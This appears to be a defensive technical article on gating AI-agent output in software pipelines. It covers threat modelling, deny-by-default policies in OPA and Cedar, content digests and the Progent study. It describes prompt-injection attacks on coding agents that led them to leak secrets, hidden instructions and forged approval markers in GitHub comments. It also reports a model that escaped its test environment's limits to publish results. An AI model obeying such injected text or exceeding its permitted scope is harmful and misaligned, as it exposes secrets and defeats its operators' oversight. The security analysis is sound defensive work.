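# Deny-by-default policies, content digests and negative controls for untrusted AI output in production pipelines

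## Why model output is treated as untrusted input

A software pipeline is the series of automated steps that takes a change from proposal to running system. Usually a developer proposes new code, machines build and test it, and a last step installs the result in production, the live system that real users and data depend on. Large language models, programs that generate text in response to other text, now write some of the patches, shell commands, database queries and deployment requests that enter these pipelines. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps, and a coding agent is an agent that works on software.

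Untrusted input is data that a program must check before acting on it, because the data may be wrong or an outsider may have shaped it. The usual example is text that a stranger types into a web form. Model output is also untrusted input, even when the company runs the model itself and wrote its prompt. An artifact is any file or package the pipeline handles, such as a program image, a patch or a report. A gate is the check that decides whether a proposed action or artifact may proceed.

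### How text becomes an effect

Take an invented company that sends its bills from a service named "invoice". A developer has asked a coding agent to fix a rounding bug. The agent writes a fix, the build system packages it, and the agent then submits this request:

```json
{
  "action": "deploy",
  "service": "invoice",
  "environment": "production",
  "image": "registry.example/invoice@sha256:3f9a1c7e5b2d8046e1c7a9350d64bf2897ae13c56f08d2b441ce7a90b83d5f6e",
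  "replicas": 4
}
```

The format is JSON, which is plain text arranged in named fields. The `image` field identifies a packaged copy of the program by its content digest, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function, here SHA-256, computes from bytes. Four replicas means four identical copies running at the same time.

A model's output is a string of characters, and it changes nothing until other software acts on it. If the output is a request to deploy `invoice`, a company's billing program, a parser first turns the text into fields. The program around the model then matches `deploy` to a function that its developers exposed as a tool, and `invoice` to an entry in a list of services. (For a patch, the match is to a file path.) The function runs with a credential, such as an access token that the production system accepts as proof that the caller may change it. That credential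 lets the function replace the billing program in response to text that, in a chat window, would be a suggestion that someone could ignore.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software risks many auditors and buyers use as a baseline, publishes the standard description of what goes wrong when a system trusts model output. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the problem as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's output before it passes to other components. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a system that forwards the output unchecked gives that person indirect access to whatever functions the output can trigger.

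OWASP describes several ways unchecked model output can cause harm. If a program feeds output straight into a system shell, which runs typed commands, an outsider may be able to run commands on the company's machine. If it builds a file path from output, a path that starts with `../../` can lead out of the intended folder. In one scenario, a user asks a chat-like feature for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the tables are deleted because nobody checks the query the model writes. In another, which involves no attacker, a general-purpose model passes its response unchecked to an extension that also offers administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance.

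OWASP's first recommended remedy is to treat the model as any other user and validate its responses before they reach backend functions. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man is stricter and advises never auto-executing model output. Taken literally, that would forbid a pipeline from accepting an agent's deployment request at all, since deploying a program means running it. The workable reading is that a pipeline should not run output merely because a model produced it.

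The entry has moved down OWASP's ranking, although its scope has reportedly grown. It began in 2023 as *LLM02*, under the name Insecure Output Handling, was fifth in the 2025 edition, and has been last since August 2026 as LLM10:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, attributes the drop to the greater urgency of the entries above it. It reports that the entry now also covers terminals that interpret control codes hidden in output, and programs that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in the output. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) adds insecure code that assistants generate at scale. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), from a firm that trains security testers, instead attributes the drop to developers already understanding the flaw and knowing how to fix it.

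MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the matching entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives some support to that last reading. It tells analysts to check whether the root cause is an older, well-known weakness. If model output ended up as an operating-system command, for instance, they should consider the existing entry for command injection. A good part of the defence is therefore already established, even though the source of the text is new.

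### Error, injection and overreach

Three things can send a bad request to the gate. The simplest is ordinary error, where the output is wrong although nobody interfered. The agent might ask for 40 replicas when the task called for 4. It might get one character of the digest wrong, which would probably do no harm, because no image would match and the deployment would stop. A correct digest for last week's build would be worse, because that image exists and the deployment would succeed, putting the rounding bug back into production.

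OWASP warns that models can name software packages that do not exist. According to HackerDNA, attackers register plausible names in advance, so that installing a package the model invented pulls in malicious code.

For its 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It combined that record with a vote among practitioners, which received three-quarters of the weight. The two differed most on Misinformation, the category for output that is wrong but credible, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. In a passage quoted by Invicti, OWASP warns that once people or programs act on what a model confidently tells them, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". The difference in ranking suggests that practitioners worry about misinformation less than they should, although the figures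 count public reports and have no denominator, so they do not give the share of outputs that fail.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Coding agents read a lot of text that strangers can write. For example, someone could file a bug report about the invoice service that tells any automated assistant to deploy a particular image. An agent that reads the report as part of its task could then include that image's digest in its next request. HackerDNA lists issue titles, wiki pages and tool responses among the places where injected instructions can appear, and notes that some Unicode characters can hide them from a human reviewer.

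A model receives the developer's instructions, the bug report and the results of earlier tool calls as one stream of tokens (small chunks of text), and nothing in the stream marks which tokens the model should treat as instructions. Databases once had a similar problem, which engineers solved with parameterised queries. These send the command and the user's value to the database separately, so nothing in the value can run as a command. Models have no such separation, and OWASP's guidance, as HackerDNA reports it, acknowledges that no reliable prevention exists today.

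Surprisingly few prompt injection incidents are on public record. Prompt injection stays first on the 2026 list because of the vote; Respan notes that it would have dropped out of the top ten on raw counts. The project's leaders attribute this to a "defense effect", in which teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims failed to recognise them, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The better argument for guarding against injection is the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, which doesn't depend on how many incidents are recorded.

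An agent can also act beyond its assigned scope. Suppose the developer asked only for a patch to review. The patch is correct and no outsider has planted anything in the agent's input, but the agent also submits a deployment request that nobody asked for. Every field in that request is accurate.

The OWASP category nearest to overreach is Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth to third in 2026. Respan gives its root causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. For example, a tool meant to read a mailbox can also send mail, a read-only feature connects through an account that can update and delete, or a high-impact action runs without anyone confirming it. All three are faults in what people granted to the system. Overreach causes damage only when a grant lets an out-of-scope output through, and the company has much firmer control over its grants than over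 the output.

A request for the wrong image can consist of exactly the same bytes whether the agent miscopied a digest, followed a planted instruction or went beyond its task. Inferring good faith from those bytes would be guesswork, so the gate's decision has to be based on the action requested.

### What good form and a prompt cannot supply

Polish is a much weaker sign of care in model output than in human writing, but readers tend to rely on it. A colleague who writes a precise deployment request has usually thought about the deployment. Training makes a model good at producing text in the right form, and it can do this just as easily when the content is wrong.

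An agent's deployment request can pass every format check and still be unauthorised. Software can verify that the request is valid JSON, that `replicas` is a whole number and that `environment` holds a recognised name. These checks stop malformed requests before they reach anything that might misread them. But 4 and 4,000 are both whole numbers, and "production" is a recognised name whether or not the agent may deploy there. Permission depends on who in the organisation authorised what, and the text of a request cannot create it. If the agent added the field `"approved": true`, the field would be well formed but would not be evidence that anyone had approved the request.

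Developers often try to deal with this in the prompt, with a line such as "never deploy to production without approval". Such a line can make the unwanted output less likely and is worth including. But it is in the same stream of text as the stranger's bug report, and nothing afterwards checks whether the output complied. An enforced rule is code outside the model that runs on every request, and the model's text cannot switch it off. When the prompt instruction fails, this code blocks a deployment that would go ahead if the prompt were the only safeguard.

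Respan says OWASP has long held that the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, should never serve as a security control. Under Excessive Agency, Respan puts the safeguards in ordinary application code and routes privileged calls through a deterministic policy engine, which always gives the same verdict on the same request under the same policy and data.

Some teams add a second model to review the first one's output. HackerDNA objects that an attacker can steer the reviewer too. That is true, but a reviewer that catches most bad requests is still useful. However, it can't set a firm limit, because an attacker who gets past it one time in fifty can try fifty times. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition of its list, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls around what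 it can access, decide and do.

### The gate in front of the invoice service

In the invented company, the agent cannot reach production itself. It sends its request to a gate, and a separate deployment program on the far side holds the credential. In outline the gate works like this:

```
receive request
fields = parse(request)
    if parsing fails:              refuse
verdict = check(fields)
    if verdict is exactly ALLOW:   pass to deployment program
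    in every other case:           refuse
```

The last line applies when the check returns a plain "no", but also when it crashes, times out or can't find a list it needs, because in each case the verdict is something other than ALLOW. A gate that refuses the request under these conditions fails closed, while one that lets it through fails open.

Suppose an AI agent requests a deployment of `invoice` to production with 4 replicas, and the request must pass a gate called `check` before it runs. Under a deny-by-default policy, the gate refuses the request unless a rule expressly allows this agent to make that deployment. A digest check computes SHA-256 over the image about to run and requires the result to match the digest in the request. As a negative control, engineers submit a known-bad version of the request, such as one for 400 replicas, to confirm that the gate refuses it.

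A negative control is not enough on its own, because a gate that refused everything would pass it. Engineers therefore also submit a positive control, a known-good case that the gate must accept. An acceptance can still be misleading, because the gate may accept a request without making the intended comparison. This is called a vacuous pass, and it can happen when a fault leaves both digests blank and the gate treats the two blanks as a match.

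Other terms help specify exactly what someone has approved. A canonical form is one agreed byte representation of a request. Without it, the same JSON request can have a different digest when its fields are reordered or its spacing changes. Provenance records where an artifact came from and which process made it, for instance that the company's build system produced this image from a particular version of the code. Approval binding ties an approval to the exact action it covers, so a manager's approval of 4 replicas of this image cannot be used to release a different image next week. Production authority is permission for a system's output to change production within a stated scope. For this agent, the scope might be one service, `invoice`, at no more than 6 replicas.

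## Threat modelling a pipeline that accepts model output

Threat modelling means working out how a system could come to harm before choosing how to protect it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen security practitioners, has teams ask what they are building, what could go wrong with it, what they will do about that, and whether they did the job well enough. It leaves the method open. For a pipeline, a workable procedure is:

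1. List the assets, meaning whatever the company can't afford to lose control of.
2. Draw how data flows between people and programs.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people control or that hold different permissions.
4. Name the adversaries and write down what each one can do.
5. List the threats.
6. Assign a control to each threat.
7. Record the risk that remains.

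If the invoice company started its threat model with the rules of its existing gate, it would miss any threat that never passes through the gate, such as an edit to the rules themselves.

### Assets, flows and boundaries

The most obvious assets are the running billing program and the customer data it reads. The deployment program's credential is another, since anyone who obtains it can skip the gate. The coding agent's two keys are also assets. The agent uses one to pay for calls to the model and the other to read the repository, the shared store of the project's code and its history, and propose changes to it. The policy file, which holds the gate's rules, and the record of what managers have approved are assets too, because someone who could alter either could get a bad deployment accepted without attacking production.

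Engineers usually draw the flows as a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* gives such diagrams four kinds of element (data flows, data stores, processes and "interactors", the people or systems outside) and adds trust boundaries for security work. A simplified drawing of the invoice pipeline looks like this:

```
strangers' reports              packages, tools and
and pull requests               tool descriptions
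        |                               |
--------|--------- boundary A ----------|--------
        v                               v
          coding agent and build system
                      |
                      |  request and image
----------------------|-- boundary B ------------
                      v
policy file ------>  gate  <------ manager's approval
                      |
----------------------|-- boundary C ------------
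                      v
      deployment program (holds credential)
                      |
                      v
                 production
```

A pull request is a proposed code change with a title and a description. Material that outsiders wrote crosses boundary A to the agent and the build system. The agent's request crosses boundary B to the gate, and an allowed request crosses boundary C to the program that can change production.

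A diagram like this is most useful when somebody objects to it. Here the policy file sits safely beside the gate, but if the company keeps that file in the same repository as the billing code, the agent can propose changes to it. The diagram then needs another arrow from the agent to the policy file, bypassing the gate. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* sets aside at least two hours for the meeting, with most of the first hour expected to go on agreeing what the system looks like and which scenarios to model.

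### Three adversaries

An outsider who can only submit text gets their power from the agent's permissions. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this outsider as someone with no role in the project who can still open a bug report, submit a pull request, fill in a form or send an email. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, because someone without authority can trick it into using its own.

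Sometimes the outsider's text starts the agent directly. To prevent this, *GitInject* (2026) suggests letting only a project's members and owners start an agent that answers bug reports. But a member may still start the agent on text that an outsider wrote, and Fendley and colleagues describe two ways to exploit that. The outsider can hide instructions where the agent will read them but the member won't see them, or submit harmless text and change it after the member has checked it. The researchers' attack-generating tool found 4,174 workflows (automated series of steps) on the code-hosting site GitHub that an outsider could hijack, though it didn't measure how many have been hijacked.

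An attacker who takes over a supplier has more direct power, because hostile code can then run inside the company's build without the attacker having to manipulate a model. The supplier might make a software package, a tool the agent calls or a base image on which the company builds its own. The agent can also bring in the supplier's code. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, written by its red team (staff who attack systems to find their faults), warns that commands for installing packages or running tests let an attacker who influences their input execute arbitrary commands. A second model set to review commands tends to accept these because developers run them routinely.

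In the third case, the model acts beyond its scope with no attacker present. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model got around the limits of its test environment and published results outside the channel its instructions allowed. A threat model that covers only deliberate attackers misses this case, so it is worth listing the model as an adversary with whatever powers the company has granted it, even though it needs no hostile motive.

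Separating the three cases helps when choosing controls. A filter on strangers' text doesn't stop a hostile package or an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. A limit on what the gate will deploy applies in all three cases, but it can't detect hostile code inside an otherwise acceptable image.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack he named Comment and Control. It targeted three widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running a project's automated steps.

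The attack crossed the equivalent of boundary A. According to Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a stranger's pull request title, bug report or comment entered the agents' input as ordinary task material. The agents could run commands on a machine that also held the project's secrets, including keys for the model services and GitHub tokens. The agents then published the secrets on GitHub, where the stranger could collect them.

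GitHub had given Copilot three more protections: a filter that removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, a scanner for leaked credentials, and a network firewall. Guan bypassed all three. The firewall was little help because it had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the agent was supposed to deliver its work.

The vendors' responses left most of this authority in place. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one command, while Google, according to Guan, added wording to the system prompt. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan argues that the attack still works in principle against Anthropic's tool, although he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. His objection seems right at least for Google's change, since changing the prompt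 doesn't remove any of the agent's tools.

Not every project was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a repository. A pull request attack therefore works only on projects that have chosen to grant those workflows secrets. The Copilot attack also worked only if a victim assigned the stranger's issue to the agent.

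The same attack on the invoice company would not reach the production credential, which lies beyond boundary C. It could still expose the agent's repository key, which an attacker could use to propose changes to the billing code under the agent's name. Microsoft (2026) recommends a "Rule of Two", under which an AI workflow should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The invoice agent breaks that rule as long as it holds the repository key.

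### STRIDE and the threat table

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that Microsoft uses to help engineers ask pointed questions about a design:

- Spoofing is using someone else's identity, as when another program submits a deployment request under the agent's name.
- Tampering is changing data without permission, for example replacing the image digest after the agent has sent its request.
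- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, which could happen if the gate kept no record of who asked for a deployment.
- Information disclosure is exposing data to people who should not have it, as the agents in Comment and Control did with secret keys.
- Denial of service is making a system unavailable to its proper users, for instance by sending the gate so many requests that an urgent fix cannot get through.
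- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one was not given, as when a stranger who may only file bug reports causes a deployment.

The STRIDE categories overlap. Prompt injection, for example, begins with text that a stranger was entitled to submit and can end in disclosure, tampering or elevation of privilege. The overlap matters little because the checklist is meant to prompt ideas. Stellar's *STRIDE template*, a form for software teams, asks for at least one issue under every letter so that nobody skips the awkward ones.

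Working through the invoice request in this way gives a table like the following. The controls are proposals for the invented company.

| Threat | Entry point | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's instruction makes the agent request the wrong image | Pull request text and bug reports | Remove hidden text before the agent reads it; allow only images built from reviewed code | Visible instructions still reach the agent, which may request an old but genuine build |
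| A changed setting makes the agent or the build run a stranger's command | Repository configuration files | Load settings only from reviewed code; deny the agent write access to them | A reviewer may approve a harmful setting that looks routine |
| A hostile package puts its own code into the billing program | Dependencies | Fix the exact version of each package; keep production credentials out of the build | The chosen version may already be hostile |
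| A supplier rewrites a tool's description so that the agent misuses the tool | Tool descriptions | Keep a reviewed copy and refuse any change until someone has read it | The tool can change its behaviour while its description stays the same |
| An edit gives the agent wider permission | The policy file | Store the file where the agent cannot write; require two people to approve changes | Both people may misread a rule that is too broad |
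| A manager approves one action and another runs | The approval screen | Show the actual fields of the request; accept the approval for those fields only | A hurried manager may approve without reading |
| The agent requests a deployment that nobody asked for | The agent's own request | Require a manager's approval; allow only `invoice`, at no more than 6 replicas | A manager may approve a deployment that is within scope but unnecessary |

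Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. A description explains what a tool does and when to use it, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as the developer's task. A supplier who can change the description can therefore try to instruct the model, even if the company never installs a new version of the tool.

Configuration files can also be dangerous, even though they hold settings rather than program code, because other programs act on those settings. NVIDIA's red team found that an agent able to write to certain start-up or settings files can get code to run without having a command tool. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, lists a 2025 case in which injected text caused GitHub Copilot to edit a configuration file, which led to an attacker's code running.

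An edit to the policy file would be worse for the invoice company. Changing one number, from 6 replicas to 400, would make the gate allow a request it is meant to refuse, and the log would show an ordinary acceptance. OWASP has teams rank their threats before they choose countermeasures. A policy edit belongs near the top because several other rows depend on the gate following the right rules.

The approval screen needs its own row even if nobody can break into it. Suppose it displays a summary written by the agent, such as "deploy the rounding fix". The summary might be wrong by accident, or a stranger's text might have shaped it, and the manager couldn't tell from the screen. The screen should instead show the service, environment, digest and replica count from the request itself, so that the decision doesn't depend on the agent's wording. A 64-character digest means little to most managers,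 so the screen should also show which version of the code the build system used to make the image.

Every row still has an entry in its last column. Stellar's template allows a business to document a risk and accept it instead of fixing it. The invoice company might accept the risk that a manager could approve an unnecessary deployment of a good build, since staff can easily undo it. Accepting the risk that an outsider can edit the policy file would be much harder to justify. Recording the decision also lets people revisit it when the facts change, for example when the company lets the agent deploy a payment service as well.

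### Threats the authors did not imagine

A threat model contains only what its participants thought of. The diagram shows the flows that someone remembered to draw. STRIDE helps people search those flows, but no step in the procedure can show that the list of threats is complete. A blank cell in the table may mean that no threat exists there or that no participant had the relevant experience. The Manifesto therefore asks for varied viewpoints and warns against relying on a single "hero" threat modeller. Microsoft's meeting guide suggests inviting people who are good at software testing, whose job already includes violating a system's assumptions.

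The invoice table has a gap of this kind, since none of its three adversaries is an employee. The most common failure NVIDIA's team found was a lack of control over who could use an agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. A colleague with no right to deploy the billing program could ask such an agent to request the deployment.

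Outside reviewers can also find gaps in a developer's defences against a threat it foresaw. Anthropic had anticipated that injected instructions might be used to steal keys through the command tool of its Claude Code GitHub Action. The action could run that tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment, with the secrets removed. Microsoft's researchers found that the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could reach a key. They reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic mitigated it on 5 May by blocking access to the sensitive files.

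An hour of automated probing without the source code produced nothing useful. The researchers found the flaw only after they gave their AI model the code and directed its work. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company asking for an outside review should share its design and code, and should not be reassured by a short external test that finds nothing.

Incident data can correct both the list of threats and their ranking, but public databases contain only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, instead searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from human readers. They checked the remaining candidates by hand and found 43 attacks, about one per 3.3 million items.

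That supports the view that hidden attacks are rare, but the attackers chose their targets with some care. More than half of the attacks addressed a specific agent the project ran, and 9 named that agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had read the project's setup first. The count is also a minimum, because Nakibly and Babo excluded instructions in visible text. Their search would have missed two of the three Comment and Control attacks.

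The researchers also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers had removed the hidden comments. This is decent evidence for the control in the first row of the invoice table, though the test covered only hidden text. Removing all hidden comments would also delete the messages that some projects use them to pass between their own agents.

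One of the 43 attacks exposes another gap in the table. A feature request for a small game bot hid an instruction to give its author a reward and keep that part secret during review. If an agent followed a similar instruction in the billing program, the build system would package the code correctly and every field of the deployment request would be accurate. The table's first row covers a stranger who gets the wrong image deployed, but in this case the image would be the one everybody meant to deploy. Only a careful reading of the code could catch the problem.

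Nakibly and Babo's original categories also left out projects that coordinate their own agents through hidden comments, which made up two-thirds of the 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI. These included 47 markers, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same marker, and a forged one could work if the program reading it doesn't check who wrote it. The researchers did not test for that check, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real markers. If the invoice company's gate took approvals from comments, its threat model would need a row for forged ones.

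Developers can learn from their own incidents in the same way. OpenAI says that its existing tests missed its model's unwanted behaviour, and that it built new tests from the failures it saw in use. Stellar's template includes a question about whether the team has found any further issues since it made the threat model. If it has, the team should add a new row and check whether the diagram lacked the flow that the problem came through.

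## Deny-by-default policy

Edward Glaser suggested in 1965 that computers should deny access by default. Ten years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it one of their eight principles for protecting information in computers, under the name "fail-safe defaults".

The argument for denying by default depends on which mistakes people notice. Suppose the invoice company's gate allows only listed actions, and someone forgets to list one that the coding agent needs. The gate blocks a legitimate request, a developer complains, and somebody corrects the list. If the gate instead blocks only listed actions, and someone forgets to list one that should be prohibited, the gate lets it through. Nobody complains, because normal work continues, and the gap can stay open until an attacker finds it.

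After Comment and Control, Anthropic blocked a single command. A list of blocked commands is hard to complete, because a model that can run commands has many ways to reach the same result.

The argument applies only to omissions. Permitting too much, such as access to every service when the agent needs only one, is a mistake as easy to miss as a forgotten prohibition.

### The decision rule

Each rule in a policy takes a request and returns true if it matches, false if it doesn't, or an error. Let A be the set of allow rules, D the set of deny rules, and C every check that the decision depends on, including the rules themselves and steps such as looking up a list. The gate allows a request r only if all three of these lines hold:

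```
some a in A gives a(r) = true
every d in D gives d(r) = false
every c in C gives a definite result within the time limit
```

An empty policy refuses everything, because nothing is allowed without a matching allow rule. One matching deny rule overrides any number of allow rules, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Many firewalls instead check rules from the top and stop at the first match, so moving one rule can change the outcome.

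Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free program that evaluates rules on behalf of other software. In its rule language, Rego, the invoice company's policy could look like this:

```rego
package gate

default allow := false

fields := {"action", "service", "environment", "image", "replicas"}

allow if {
    input.caller == "invoice-agent"
    object.keys(input.request) == fields
    input.request.action == "deploy"
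    input.request.service == "invoice"
    input.request.environment == "production"
    startswith(input.request.image, "registry.example/invoice@sha256:")
    input.request.image in data.reviewed_images
    input.request.replicas in {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}
}
```

Every line inside the last pair of braces must be true. The gate sets `caller` after checking the agent's credential, so the agent can't claim to be someone else by supplying a different name. The company's build system maintains `reviewed_images`, a list of images built from reviewed code.

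If the agent leaves out `replicas`, the last line has no value to test, so the rule doesn't match and the result is the default, `false`. A gate could instead fill in the missing value, such as 1 replica, but it should do this before the check and pass on the completed request. Otherwise, the deployment program might fill in a different number.

The policy needs the comparison with `fields` to catch unknown fields. Suppose the deployment program also accepts an optional `command` field that replaces the program an image normally starts. A policy that tested only the five expected fields would allow a request that also contained `command`, and the deployment program would start the replacement.

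Here is how the gate treats four versions of the agent's request:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice`, a reviewed image named by its digest, 4 replicas | Allow | Every line of the allow rule holds |
| The same, but for the service `payments` | Refuse | No allow rule covers that service |
| The same as the first, but with the image `registry.example/invoice:stable` | Refuse | The request names the image by a tag |
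| The first request again, but OPA does not answer in time | Refuse | The gate has no definite result |

The company can move a tag such as `stable` from one image to another, so a tag that pointed to a reviewed image during the check could point to a different one by the time the deployment program fetched it. The documentation for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, warns of a similar problem with people's names. If a policy grants access to "alice" and Alice leaves, a new employee who takes over that username also gets any permissions that staff forgot to remove. The documentation recommends writing policies with identifiers that never change and that nobody can reuse.

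The fourth request is identical to the first and would have passed if OPA had responded. The gate has to refuse it itself, since an engine that has timed out can't return a decision. The gate's log should record "no decision" separately from a refusal under the rules, so that staff look for the fault in the engine. The agent can submit the request again later.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that controls which AI models PayPal's staff and programs may call. The gateway, which uses OPA, denies requests when its control service is down or an access rule fails to evaluate, and it won't start with an invalid policy. But if the service that collects usage measurements fails, requests continue as normal. That seems sensible, because a gap in the statistics does not give anyone access they should not have.

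### When no rule matches

In Open Policy Agent (OPA), the result when no rule matches depends partly on how the policy is written. According to OPA's *REST API Reference*, a query for a rule that didn't match returns status code 200 (success) with no `result` field. A gate that checked only the status code would let the deployment go ahead, as would one that refused only when `result` was `false`.

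The line `default allow := false` makes Open Policy Agent (OPA) return an explicit `false` instead of no result when no `allow` rule applies. OPA's *Rego Keyword Examples* demonstrates this for access control with a request that lacks the fields the rules test. The gate should still proceed only on an explicit `true`, because if someone misspells the rule's name in the query, the default doesn't apply and OPA replies with no result.

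Cedar's engine always returns Deny when no policy matches, so policy writers can't forget to set that default. Cedar calls this an implicit deny; an explicit deny occurs when a `forbid` policy matches. The engine's response also lists the policies that decided the result. This list is empty for an implicit deny, so staff can tell a missing permission from a deliberate prohibition.

Both systems can lose a prohibition when data is missing. Suppose the invoice company had written its replica limit in Cedar as a separate `forbid` policy:

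```
permit (principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
        action == Action::"deploy",
        resource == Service::"invoice");

forbid (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when { context.replicas > 6 };
```

If a request arrives without `replicas`, the `forbid` policy tries to read a value that doesn't exist and returns an error. Cedar skips policies that return errors, so only the `permit` policy applies and the engine returns Allow. The deployment program might then set the number of copies itself.

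Open Policy Agent (OPA) has a similar weakness. Its *Policy Language* documentation includes a rule that should report a user from a forbidden location but produces nothing because the request lacks a username, which the rule needs only for its error message. By default, OPA also treats most errors inside its built-in functions as missing values. The `strict-builtin-errors` option makes these errors stop the evaluation, and a gate that follows the decision rule above should turn it on.

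The simplest protection in either language is to write a limit as a condition of the permission. If the `permit` policy included `context.replicas <= 6`, a missing value would keep the permission from applying, and the engine would return Deny. Deny rules are still useful for broad bans that should hold whatever permissions people add later, such as a ban on all deployments during monthly billing.

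Cedar's designers considered refusing a request whenever any policy returned an error, but decided against it because an application that had worked well with 100 policies might deny every request after someone added a faulty 101st. Version 4.11.0 of Cedar's core code still skips policies that return errors and offers no other mode. The response lists every policy that failed, so an application that needs a stricter gate can refuse the request whenever that list isn't empty.

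That reasoning is persuasive for a photo-sharing site, where one bad rule could lock out every user, but less so for a deployment gate, which has few rules and handles deployments that can mostly wait an hour. A middle course is to skip faulty allow rules but refuse the request if a deny rule is faulty. Skipping an allow rule is safe because it only removes a reason to allow the request, while skipping a deny rule could let a prohibited request through. This departs from the third line of the decision rule, but it would prevent many of the outages that worried Cedar's designers.

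Cedar's validator can catch many of these errors before a policy goes live. It compares policies with a schema, which describes the fields requests should contain, and detects misspelt fields and rules that read an optional field without checking that it exists. It would have caught the faulty `forbid` policy if the schema had marked `replicas` as optional. If the schema had marked the field as required, the gate would have had to reject any request without it.

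A mature security tool can also have an open default. in-toto is an open-source framework for checking that each step of a software build used and produced the files it should. A project's owner writes an ordered list of rules about those files, and once a rule accepts a file, later rules no longer apply to it. The list ends with an implicit `ALLOW *`, which accepts any file not covered by an earlier rule. If the invoice build produced an unexpected program file, the check would pass unless the owner had written `DISALLOW *` as the last line. A company that adopts such a tool should test its default with an unlisted file.

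### Rules on arguments

Permission to use a tool is usually much wider than the task requires. A policy that lets the agent call `deploy` without restricting how would allow it to deploy any image to any service with 4,000 replicas. The rules therefore also have to limit the arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool. Commercial products now support this. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a Cedar policy in Amazon's AgentCore service for AI agents can set conditions on a tool's parameters.

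Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on agents under attack with *Progent*, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. It tries the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that no rule matches. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, which involves posting a summary to the user's own Slack account, `alice`. Another email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the forwarding because no rule permits sending email. The Slack rule permits messages only to `alice`, so the attacker can't use Slack to send the inbox to someone else.

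People can't write a separate policy for every task, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. A separate program called an SMT solver, which can settle certain logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. If P is the old policy, P′ the new one, and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, the solver tests whether

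```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

A policy update takes effect automatically if every call the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. Any other update would widen the agent's permissions and needs approval, so a model that an attacker has fooled can't quietly extend them.

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. The agent and the policy writer both ran on an August 2024 version of gpt-4o. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

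| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| Policy written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Policy updated during the task, every widening approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that on both benchmarks the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. With other models as the agent, task completion stayed the same or fell slightly when there was no attack, and rose when there was one.

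The 1.0% is a stronger result than it looks because the researchers set Progent to approve every request for wider permissions, as a careless user might, which effectively turned off the solver's protection. The 0% deserves less weight because they assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were requests for wider permissions, which suggests that a real reviewer would have few to read.

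Newer models resist planted instructions better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without a policy and 0.5% with one. The policy prevents fewer attacks than it does with older models, but it still stops most of those that would otherwise succeed.

The AgentDojo test also included a simpler defence, in which a model chose the tools a task needed and removed the rest. It let through more attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks. It could not restrict a tool's arguments, so it had to either remove a tool the task needed or allow every use of it, including the attacker's.

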